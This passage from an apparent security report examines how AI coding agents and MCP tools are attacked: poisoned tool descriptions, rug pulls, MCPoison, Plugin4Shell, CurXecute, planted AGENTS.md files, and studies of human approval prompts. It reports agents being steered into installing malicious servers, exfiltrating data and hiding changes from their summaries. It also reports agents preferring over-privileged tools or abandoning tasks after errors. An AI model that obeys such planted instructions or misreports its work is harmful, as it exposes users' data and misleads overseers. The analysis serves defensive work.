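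### Rules on arguments

A tool that the agent needs can still do harm if it receives the wrong arguments, and RACG doesn't prevent this. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds rules about arguments as well as tools, and blocks any call that matches no rule. For example, a rule can allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. For `get_rate`, a rule could allow only a three-letter currency code and a date, which would block a call that contained a stolen SSH key.

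A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the request is to carry out a to-do list in an email, and the list turns out to include a Slack message. The agent now needs a tool that the first rules didn't allow. Progent compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′ using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the new rules take effect automatically only when:

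A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The model can remove permissions without approval, but it needs approval to add any. The operator can have a person decide on each addition, refuse all additions, or accept them all. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, about 6% of updates required approval.

With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 1.0% against one that used Progent. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues accepted every proposed addition to the rules in these tests, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates are mostly evidence that GPT-4o wrote good rules, not that the approval step stopped the attacks. The first set of rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

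*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a language model to ignore malicious instructions when it updates the rules. The solver largely addresses this weakness if a careful person reviews the additions, but not if the system accepts them automatically.

Poisoned tools cause trouble earlier, when the model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of available tools. Shi and colleagues treat both as trustworthy and assume that attackers can change only what tools return. The model would therefore read a poisoned description and could turn its false claim about where emails must go into a rule. Progent also accepts fixed rules from a person, and the model's rules can't allow anything the fixed rules forbid. An operator could use fixed rules to limit email to known domains or payments to known accounts,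 regardless of any tool's description.

Argument rules leave the same gaps as Tool-Guard, namely manipulated tool choice and servers that do something extra after a correct call.

### Confining the server's code

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the code itself with a system based on Android's app permissions. Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a file that lists what it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves specific folders, addresses and secrets, and the server runs in a container that gives it access to nothing else. An exchange-rate server could then reach one website but not the bookkeeper's documents.

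The researchers tested AgentBound on a server they wrote to steal an SSH key. Without confinement, the server stole the key. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it, and with full confinement it couldn't read the key. AgentBound also blocked two servers, one for maps and one for weather, whose code secretly changed the address they contacted. AgentBound added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

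Almost no existing server has a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them for 296 popular servers. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers need the network and 74.1% need to read files, so at least 57% need both, a combination useful for stealing data. A container helps only if the operator limits it to particular folders and addresses.

The reported accuracy of 80.9% for these manifests is based on few replies. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters didn't reply. The published percentages imply that 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The reported accuracy matches 17 acceptances among the 21 who had decided. A comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand is more informative. The model matched 787 of 816 individual decisions, but got the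 whole manifest right for only 28 of 48 servers. Most of its mistakes left out a permission that the researchers had included, which would be more likely to break a server than to expose the user.

A dishonest publisher can still request more access than a tool needs, because Bühler and colleagues expect the manifest to come with the server. The user then has to notice, for example, that a currency tool doesn't need the Documents folder. The container also installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so harmful code that runs during installation might be able to send out any files or secrets the user has already granted access to.

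Confinement can't stop a server from misusing the access it needs. postmark-mcp had to contact an email service, and a blind copy travels through the same service as the original message. With a remote server, the operator has no code to confine.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container, with files read-only by default, network access limited to approved addresses, and none of the host's credentials. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that sandboxes can block legitimate work and can't prevent prompt injection on their own. A fully confined server can still supply a poisoned tool description, so filtering is still needed alongside confinement.

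### Agents that choose more power than they need

A filter limits which tools an agent may use, but the agent still chooses among them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents make that choice. Each of their 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. For instance, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company database. The ordinary tools can also return temporary errors unrelated to permissions.

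Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, but under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents were much more likely to use a powerful tool after ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

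An attacker might be able to exploit this, because whoever controls a poisoned tool also controls its error messages. The tool could fail on purpose to push the agent towards a more powerful one. Yang and colleagues didn't test deliberate failures, but the temporary errors in their tests had much the same effect.

Parkinson and colleagues used the same scenarios to test whether it helps to tell agents how powerful each tool is. They labelled every tool description with a class and a cost from 1 to 10, and tested the labels with and without an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. The table shows how often six of their eight models used a powerful tool at any point.

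| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B used one before trying all the ordinary tools in 38.4% of scenarios without labels and 19.1% with them, but its overall use of powerful tools barely fell. In one scenario it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used a powerful tool, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction told agents to retry, which may explain why adding it helped more than labels alone.

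Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. With the instruction, it completed 32.0% and used powerful tools even less often.

Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a supplement to enforcement. They warn that the labels must come from a trusted source, because a publisher could label a dangerous tool harmless. If the operator leaves powerful tools out of a role, the agent can't use them after an error. This is easy in a benchmark where the ordinary tools always suffice, but a real operator must first work out which tools each role can do without.

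## Operator approval of tool configuration

Per-role filtering requires someone to decide which tools each role gets. Operator approval means that a human operator decides whether to admit a tool into an agent's configuration, before the agent first receives the tool and again whenever the tool changes. A program then enforces the decision. This program can be the same proxy that filters tools by role.

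### What the operator approves

An approval covers whatever the operator's record of it names. If the record says only "the exchange-rate tool", it also covers every later version published under that name, including one that steals invoices. A useful record is much more specific. For `get_rate` it might look like this (the company, the address and the shortened hashes are invented):

```json
{
  "server": "currency-rates",
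  "publisher": "Example Rates Ltd",
  "version": "2.4.1",
  "code_sha256": "9f2c...",
  "dependencies_sha256": "c07e...",
  "definitions_sha256": "41ab...",
  "credentials": [],
  "network": ["rates.example.com"],
  "roles": ["bookkeeping"]
}
```

The three strings ending in dots are hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Pinning ties the approval to an exact version or a hash, so that a changed tool no longer matches. A hash is stronger because some systems let a publisher reassign a version number to different files.

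The code, its dependencies and the definitions that the model reads can each change independently, so each needs its own hash. The remaining fields limit what the tool receives. This record gives `get_rate` no credentials, so if version 2.5 requests the ledger password, the operator has to approve that as well. The operator also has to approve a new network address, or a payroll team's use of a tool approved only for bookkeeping.

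Per-call approval covers only the call being made. A bookkeeper who confirms a call to `add_entry` can check the supplier and the amount, but she doesn't see the other descriptions in the model's context that may have led to the call. By then, any local server has also been running since the host started. Operator approval happens before the descriptions enter the context and before local servers start, but it can't establish whether a particular payment is right, because that requires knowing the invoice.

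Several coding agents ask developers whether they trust a project folder before working in it. Clicking "Trust" covers every file in the folder, including configuration files that the developer hasn't opened. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that the security firm Forever Security found that a local file in a project could read the rest of the disk in Claude Desktop and VS Code. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the firm's reports because the developer had already trusted the folder, although Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed a day later. Gal Weizman of Forever says people always click "Trust" because the agent is unusable otherwise. Even a developer who thinks carefully about the question is agreeing to work on the project, not to let a file in it read everything else on the computer.

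Installing a plugin, which can bundle skills, commands and MCP servers, raises a similar problem. Red Hat (2026) points out that a skill in a plugin may invoke a command, which calls a script, which reaches an MCP server. The user has consented only to the install, not to any of these individually.

### From request to re-approval

Security firms recommend parts of an approval procedure. In 2025, Invariant Labs advised hosts to pin servers and tools, and to check a hash of each tool's description before using the tool. Aviatrix, a cloud security vendor, recommends keeping a list of approved tools and servers, with pinned versions and description hashes, and blocking everything else by default. Combining these recommendations would give the following procedure for `get_rate`.

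1. **Request.** The bookkeeping team asks for an exchange-rate tool and says what it needs it for. The operator checks whether an approved tool already does the job, and finds out from the publisher's own documentation which package is the official one.
2. **Review.** The operator reads the text that the model will see, which means the complete descriptions and schemas. For a skill, this includes every instruction file and the pages it links to. If the code is available, somebody reviews that too.
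3. **Pinning.** The operator records the hashes of exactly what the reviewer saw.
4. **Assignment.** The operator chooses the roles, credentials and network addresses. The operator, not the publisher, also writes the labels that the filter uses.
5. **Comparison.** Each time the host is about to load the tool, a program computes the hashes again and compares them with the record.
6. **Blocking.** If anything differs, the tool stays unavailable until a person has looked at the difference and approved it.

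The operator has to review the raw tool definitions, because a host's settings page may show only a summary. Invariant Labs suggests that hosts display the whole description and mark which parts the model sees and which the user normally sees.

A local server's code must pass the comparison before the host starts it, since harmful code can act at once. The host also needs to check the tool definitions whenever they enter the model's context, which can happen in the middle of a session. If it compared them only at startup, a server could supply a clean list then and a poisoned one when the host's copy expired five minutes later. This is the basic form of a rug pull. For detection, Aviatrix advises hashing tool descriptions and alerting on any change. That helps an investigator, but an alert is a poor substitute for blocking because the model may have read the new description before anyone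 reads the alert.

A server with several tools also needs one hash for each tool. MCP servers may show different tools to different callers, so a single hash of the whole list would fail to match for harmless reasons. It would also be hard to tell whether an existing tool had changed or the publisher had added a new one. A new tool on an approved server still needs approval.

samy-blog, a personal blog, describes a small version of steps 3, 5 and 6, called Seal. After the user reviews a plugin, Seal writes the SHA-256 hash of every file to a list named seal.json. Before each load, the agent computes the hashes again, and it flags or blocks the plugin if a file has changed, appeared or disappeared. The design needs no secret keys and works with any agent that implements it. Its weak point is that the list sits in the same repository as the project. Someone who can change both the plugin and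 the list can make them match, so the protection depends on a colleague noticing the changed list in code review. An agent with permission to edit the project could do the same. The approval record is safer somewhere that neither the agent nor the tool's publisher can write.

Pinning also works only if the code does not change. The dependencies of Corelight's pinned server changed nearly three times a week. An operator who ran 20 such servers and required approval for every change would face more than 50 decisions a week, most of them about routine updates that nobody in the company had asked for. Freezing the whole installation first solves this problem.

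Help Net Security reports that Corelight did this with five servers. It tied each server to one commit, a recorded state of the source code, and installed it once from a list of dependencies with their hashes. It then launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks, staff and agents started the five servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time. The servers now changed only when somebody decided to change them, though two weeks is a short period.

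Frozen code doesn't receive later security fixes, however. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, some of them important for security. James Lagermann, who ran the work, has his own servers checked for known vulnerabilities every night, then updates any affected server the next morning and records the change. A company without someone to do this may swap the risk of a hijacked update for the risk of a known flaw that never gets fixed.

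The delay from approval is sometimes useful. An operator who waits a day will avoid hijacked releases that registries remove within hours, but not a longer campaign like the one on skills.sh.

### What the protocol and the hosts require

The Model Context Protocol specification leaves most decisions about approving tool configuration to the host. It recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but this concerns approval of each call, not of the configuration. When a tool definition changes, it is up to the host whether to compare it with the old one and whether to request anyone's approval.

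Hosts handle approval differently. Cursor asks the user to approve an MCP server when it first finds the server in a project's configuration. Since version 1.3, it also asks again after any edit to the server's entry, which holds the server's name, the command that starts it and the command's arguments. The next case explains why Cursor added the second request.

According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), OpenAI's Codex follows a folder's instruction file only if the folder is trusted, and a folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Anthropic's Claude Code normally asks a person before saving a sensitive settings change, and often refuses changes that look wrong. Both products update installed plugins in the background by default, so new plugin code can arrive without the user approving it.

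ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* summarises a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, which found a gap in Claude Code's consent rules. A configuration file in a project could start a malicious MCP server without warning the user. Anthropic has since fixed this. Check Point considers the problem wider than the individual flaws, because many coding agents automatically trust a project's settings files and MCP servers, even those added in an outsider's proposed change.

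None of these rules is the full procedure. They mostly rely on approval from the user, who may not be the operator, and that approval mostly covers the configuration entry or the folder. An entry can stay the same while the package it names, the server's descriptions or a linked web page changes.

### MCPoison: an approval tied to a name

In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of Check Point Research reported a flaw in Cursor that they named MCPoison. Cursor showed users a server entry and asked them to approve it, but tied the stored approval only to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit the configuration file afterwards could keep the name and replace the command. Cursor then ran the new command without asking, both after the change and each time the user opened the project.

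Software teams share project files through a common repository, so the attacker could be a colleague or someone who had taken over a colleague's account. The victim would approve a harmless server once and later receive a harmful version through a routine sync. The host ran the command itself, so the attacker didn't need to deceive the language model or hide instructions in a tool description.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives two severity scores, 7.2 and 8.8 out of 10. The assessors differ only on whether someone who can write to a shared repository already has high privileges. In a team where every developer has write access, the higher score seems more realistic. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 4 August 2025, but Check Point published its findings only the next day.

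Check Point had told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July, and version 1.3 came out on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Check Point tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even one added space, now brings up a prompt, and the modified server can't run until the user approves it.

Cursor is right to prompt for approval again whenever the configuration entry changes, although some prompts will be pointless because only a space has changed. But the approval still covers only the entry. If the command tells a launcher to fetch the latest version of a package, the publisher can release a harmful version without the command changing, so Cursor won't prompt the operator again.

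An approval prompt must also show the user what they are approving. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) records a later flaw in Cursor versions up to 1.7.28. A crafted link for installing an MCP server could bypass the standard warning and hide the command that would run if the user accepted the server. MCPoison differed in that the user saw the original command, but Cursor ran another one.

### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody checked

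Plugins for coding agents are often stored in repositories managed with Git, which records successive versions of source code and identifies each version, or commit, by a hash. A marketplace can review a plugin at one commit and publish that commit's hash as a pin. The agents' software is then supposed to install exactly that commit.

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in four coding agents, which it called Plugin4Shell. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code, while the pin still looked intact and the marketplace's review was still accurate for the pinned commit.

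ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that the agents never compared the commit active after the download with the one they had requested. This comparison is the fifth step in the procedure above. A program has to make it using the files it is about to run, because requesting the right version does not show that the right version was downloaded.

Plugin4Shell could affect even users who had followed every rule, because Claude Code and Codex repeated the same download during automatic updates. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the update could put the substituted code into a plugin that was already installed. An attacker could publish a good plugin and wait, or take over a plugin that somebody else had written. AIR says takeovers are common, and that it found 925 skills in active use that outsiders had taken from their original maintainers,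 reaching 134,000 agents. Both figures come from AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace and a filtering product.

The vendors' responses differed:

| Host | Response to Plugin4Shell |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix when AIR published its findings |
| Gemini CLI | No fix; Google advises users to move to Antigravity |

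GitHub replied that its own platform forbids the misleading references the attack requires. The researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere, and some of those hosts allow such references. The objection seems right, because a check inside the agent would protect users wherever the plugin came from.

Google announced on 19 May that Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI (Lyalin and Mullen, *An important update*, 2026). AIR told the vendors about the flaw in June, so its report can't have caused the retirement. Help Net Security's statement that Google deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching it may therefore mislead readers about the order of events. The retirement is also a weaker excuse for leaving the flaw unfixed than it sounds, because Google withdrew the service only from free users and individual subscribers. *Gemini CLI's Short Life and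 Google's Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (FOSS Force, 2026) quotes Google's assurance that organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences would keep their access and continue to receive updates, but the flaw remained unfixed for these paying customers.

Even with a fixed agent, automatic updates install each new commit that the marketplace's reviewer approves, although the operator hasn't approved anything since the first installation. An operator who wants to approve each change has to turn automatic updates off or run a private marketplace that contains only reviewed versions. Red Hat describes weaker safeguards for Claude Code plugins than AIR does. According to Red Hat, updates have no version pinning or content hash, and reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's main branch at that moment. Both accounts can be true if some marketplaces pin their plugins and others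 don't, in which case the operator should find out which kind a plugin comes from.

### AIR's test skill: the page behind the link

Three months earlier, AIR had shown how an attacker could carry out an attack without changing any approved file. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a skill that AIR built, put on a popular marketplace and promoted with an Instagram advertisement. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent agents to an outside web page that AIR could rewrite at any time.

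Every skill scanner that AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe. AIR then changed the page, and says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The new content only collected the user's email address because the skill was a demonstration, but an attacker could have chosen something more harmful.

The files the scanners examined were harmless and never changed, so the scanners weren't exactly wrong, and a hash of those files would have matched at every load. Cursor's re-approval rule and the fix for Plugin4Shell wouldn't have helped either, because both compare something that AIR never changed.

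During review, the simplest way for an operator to deal with the link is to replace it with a copy of the linked page and hash the copy along with the rest of the skill. The skill will then miss the publisher's later corrections until somebody approves a new copy, as with any pinned tool. If copying isn't practical, the operator can block the address or refuse the skill.

An MCP server in a container is easy to restrict to the network addresses in its approval record, but skills need more care. A skill may have no program of its own and only instruct the agent to open a page with its ordinary browsing tool. The host then has to control which addresses the agent itself may visit, which is feasible for a bookkeeping role but much harder for a research role that needs the open web. Refusing every skill that contains a link would exclude many good ones, because legitimate skills also link to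 outside documentation.

### Agents that change their own configuration

Approval procedures are normally designed for tools that a person adds, but a coding agent may also be able to add them, because its list of tools is often a file. If the agent can edit that file, anyone who gets instructions into its context can try to make it install a tool.

Cursor had this problem in 2025, separately from MCPoison. SecurityWeek reports that Cursor didn't require approval when an agent created an MCP configuration file, so hidden instructions in material the agent was reading could lead it to add a new server and run code. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, named it CurXecute. According to SC Media, an edit the agent suggested was saved to disk immediately, and the command ran even if the user then rejected the edit. Aim reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, which also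 fixed MCPoison.

Forever Security reported a similar attack on Codex on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Forever had stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it was in a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions about a project, and this one looked like routine engineering guidelines. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers suspect a website saved it through the browser, which can happen without a click.

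Forever then repeated the attack on an isolated machine. When somebody opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, the agent first added a server called "project tools" to its own settings and then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* confirms that every later session loaded the attacker's server, whichever folder the user was in. Most attempts used a harmless program in place of the malware, and more than 90% of all attempts succeeded.

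Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, with instructions to change the address where it sends requests to Anthropic's model. The agent made the change in about half the tests, and the researchers could then capture the user's login token. Their server could also impersonate the model and send the agent commands to run. An approval record should therefore cover the address of the model service as well as the tools, since careful review of the tools achieves little if an attacker can replace the model that uses them.

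Forever says there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because an agent that obeys its folder's instruction file is working as designed. That fairly describes reading the file, but it is less convincing for what came next, because a host could let the agent read the folder's instructions and still refuse to load a server that no person has approved. Cursor treated a very similar gap as a vulnerability in 2025. Under the procedure above, "project tools" would match no approval record, so the host would never start it. This would stop the attacker's server from coming back in every later session, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the first installation of function-color, because a coding agent can usually install packages through its command line.

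NVIDIA describes another attack through an instruction file, in which a compromised software library writes the AGENTS.md. The file contains instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs and omit the delay from its summaries of the changes. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack doesn't significantly add to the risk that a compromised library already poses. That reasoning is sound in NVIDIA's case, because the library was already running on the machine and could do harm without the agent. It doesn't apply to the Downloads folder case, where the attacker had no code on the computer until the agent fetched it.

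Forever advises users to keep agents out of the Downloads folder, read any instruction file they didn't write, check the agent's settings for servers and addresses they don't recognise, and leave approval prompts and sandboxes on. The advice about Downloads goes against a common habit, since roughly half of Forever's customers run a coding agent there at least sometimes. Checking the settings by hand also finds an unfamiliar server only after it has run. A company can do better by keeping the approved list where the agent has no permission to write, for example on the central proxy or under an administrator's account, and having the host load only what is on it.

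### Does permission make a local server safe?

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes a public dispute in April 2026 that was also about whether user permission is enough. Researchers at OX Security found that an application called GPT Researcher let people configure their own local MCP server by entering the command to start it. The application ran any command they entered on its host machine, even if no MCP server started. OX traced this behaviour through a component made by LangChain, which provides software for building agents, to Anthropic's original MCP code.

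OX called this a systemic vulnerability in the protocol. It said it had run commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers, and that its disclosures to more than 30 projects had led to ten vulnerability entries rated high or critical. It argued that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix a danger in the official software they build on.

LangChain and Anthropic both responded that the behaviour was expected. Anthropic said it didn't consider the reported issue a valid vulnerability, because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to say that developers should use local-server adapters with caution and are responsible for securing the code.

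Anthropic has a good argument for the feature itself, since a local MCP server is a program and the host can't start a program without running a command. The protocol can't determine which programs the operator wants. A fixed list of allowed commands wouldn't help much either, because any such list would include ordinary launchers, which can download and run almost any package.

The reply fits a developer's own computer, where a permission prompt can go to the person whose files are at risk. It doesn't fit a web service like the one OX examined, where the person who enters the command may be a stranger and the machine belongs to the company that runs the service. If that stranger is an attacker, they can grant every permission the software requires, because it accepts the user's consent in place of the operator's.

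Permission also can't be assumed on a personal computer. With CurXecute, the command ran whether the user accepted or rejected it, and in Forever's tests Codex added a server to its own settings. Anthropic's defence holds only if the host asks before anything runs, shows the real command, and asks somebody entitled to decide. OX is right that many developers will get at least one of these wrong. As a sensible compromise, the official development kits could refuse any command that isn't on a list the operator controls, unless a developer deliberately turns the check off. Local servers would still work, and developers who forgot about the problem would be protected.

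### What pinning can't do

Pinning preserves whatever the operator approved. If the tool was already harmful when it was approved, it will pass every later comparison with the approved version, and the agent will keep loading it. OX's survey suggests that this is the usual case, in which the defence depends entirely on the first review.

A program can also change its behaviour without changing its files, so its hash stays the same. It might wait for a certain date, or download further instructions when it runs, as the setup guide in the skills.sh campaign had agents do. Confining the server to approved addresses helps because it leaves the program fewer places to get instructions from.

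For a remote server, the operator can hash only what the server sends. A host can store the definitions of a remote `get_rate` and block the tool if someone adds a sentence about payments to a description. But the publisher could start sending every call's arguments to a third party without changing the definitions or the replies. The operator can't verify the version number in an approval record, so approving the tool means trusting how the publisher will behave later.

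Because a remote server's code is hidden from the operator, the other fields of the record matter more. The operator can give the server a credential that can only read exchange rates, and keep it out of roles that handle private files. Some publishers also offer a copy that the operator can run locally. This avoids the hidden code but gives the server access to the operator's own machine, so it makes sense only in a container.

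Approving a remote server shouldn't give it access to the user's computer, but a flaw in the host can break that assumption too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a vulnerability in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on Windows. A malicious remote server could run code on the developer's machine during login, without further consent. Pillar Security reported the flaw at the end of August 2026. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied a month later that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", though by Pillar's account it released a fix on 28 September without a public advisory. Anomaly's position leaves whoever connects a server solely responsible for judging it, but that person had agreed to use a remote service and had no way to know that OpenCode would let it run programs on their computer.

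## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

Operator approval and per-call approval both depend on a person's judgement. They add protection only if that person refuses harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. Researchers have begun to measure this, but mostly with users who approve single tool calls while an agent works. None of the user studies below asked an operator to review a server's tool definitions and decide whether to admit them, so any conclusion about operators is an inference from these results.

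### What the approver sees

In Invariant Labs' first experiment, Cursor asked the user to confirm the call that carried the stolen SSH key, but its dialog didn't show the whole argument. The user saw a request to add two numbers and had no reason to refuse it.

A prompt can also show the complete request and still reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. Long commands are no easier to judge. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, Codex displayed a chain of shell commands and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Accepting would presumably have allowed later edits to other files too.

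Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a decision (six reports fall into both groups). Because the collection includes only failures, these counts can't show how often a prompt prevented harm. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports, so most of the cases had no attacker.

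### An experiment with four prompts

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much a better prompt helps. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the request looks wrong only to someone who knows how the agent made the file.

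The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six harmful ones, making 960 decisions in total. The simplest version briefly described the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third also quoted the user's original restriction and listed everything the agent had done in chronological order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

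| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Even with the worst prompt, people refused 45% of the harmful requests and only 8% of the harmless ones, so it added some protection. Better prompts made people more accurate as well as more cautious. From the first prompt to the last, approvals of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points, while refusals of harmless ones rose by only six.

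Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The evidence that stating the consequence helps is weaker. Stating it accounts for ten fewer harmful approvals out of 120, but after statistical adjustment the plausible effect ranges from a 20-point improvement to a four-point deterioration. It made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

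People also missed violations visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. They approved ten of 40 such requests when shown the full log, and seven of 40 when shown the stated consequence. The redirected email in Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment would belong in this group, so showing users the attacker's address would help, but some would still approve the email.

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, a far higher share than most users will meet. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful. At the rates in the table, someone shown the short description would approve five or six of the ten, refuse about 82 harmless requests, and spend four and a half hours deciding. Someone shown the stated consequence would approve two or three, refuse about 140 harmless requests, and spend more than nine hours. Hardly anyone would keep that up. Hossain and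 colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from answering too many approval prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems ask for approval during a task. One request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command. Developers have to stop work to answer each one, and the actions they are asked to approve are nearly always harmless.

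For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described skipping review entirely when a deadline was three hours away.

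These are people's accounts of their own behaviour, so their actual behaviour is probably worse. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts. That doesn't show carelessness by itself, because a careful user would approve at least as many if nearly all the requests were legitimate. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people shown the short description approved 92% of harmless requests, but the sign of carelessness was that they also approved 55% of harmful ones.

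About three-quarters of the practitioners surveyed said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. This approach makes sense for preventing accidents, since reading a file can't destroy it, but it works poorly against a poisoned tool that steals data, because the theft starts with a read. Most respondents said they would never give an agent sensitive data, but they can apply that rule only if the approval prompt makes clear which file the agent wants.

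### Asking less often

One remedy is to let people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The assistant took these extra actions without any attacker prompting it.

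One group approved or refused every action. A second group ruled only on actions that a language model referred to them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| | Every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
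| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Extra actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

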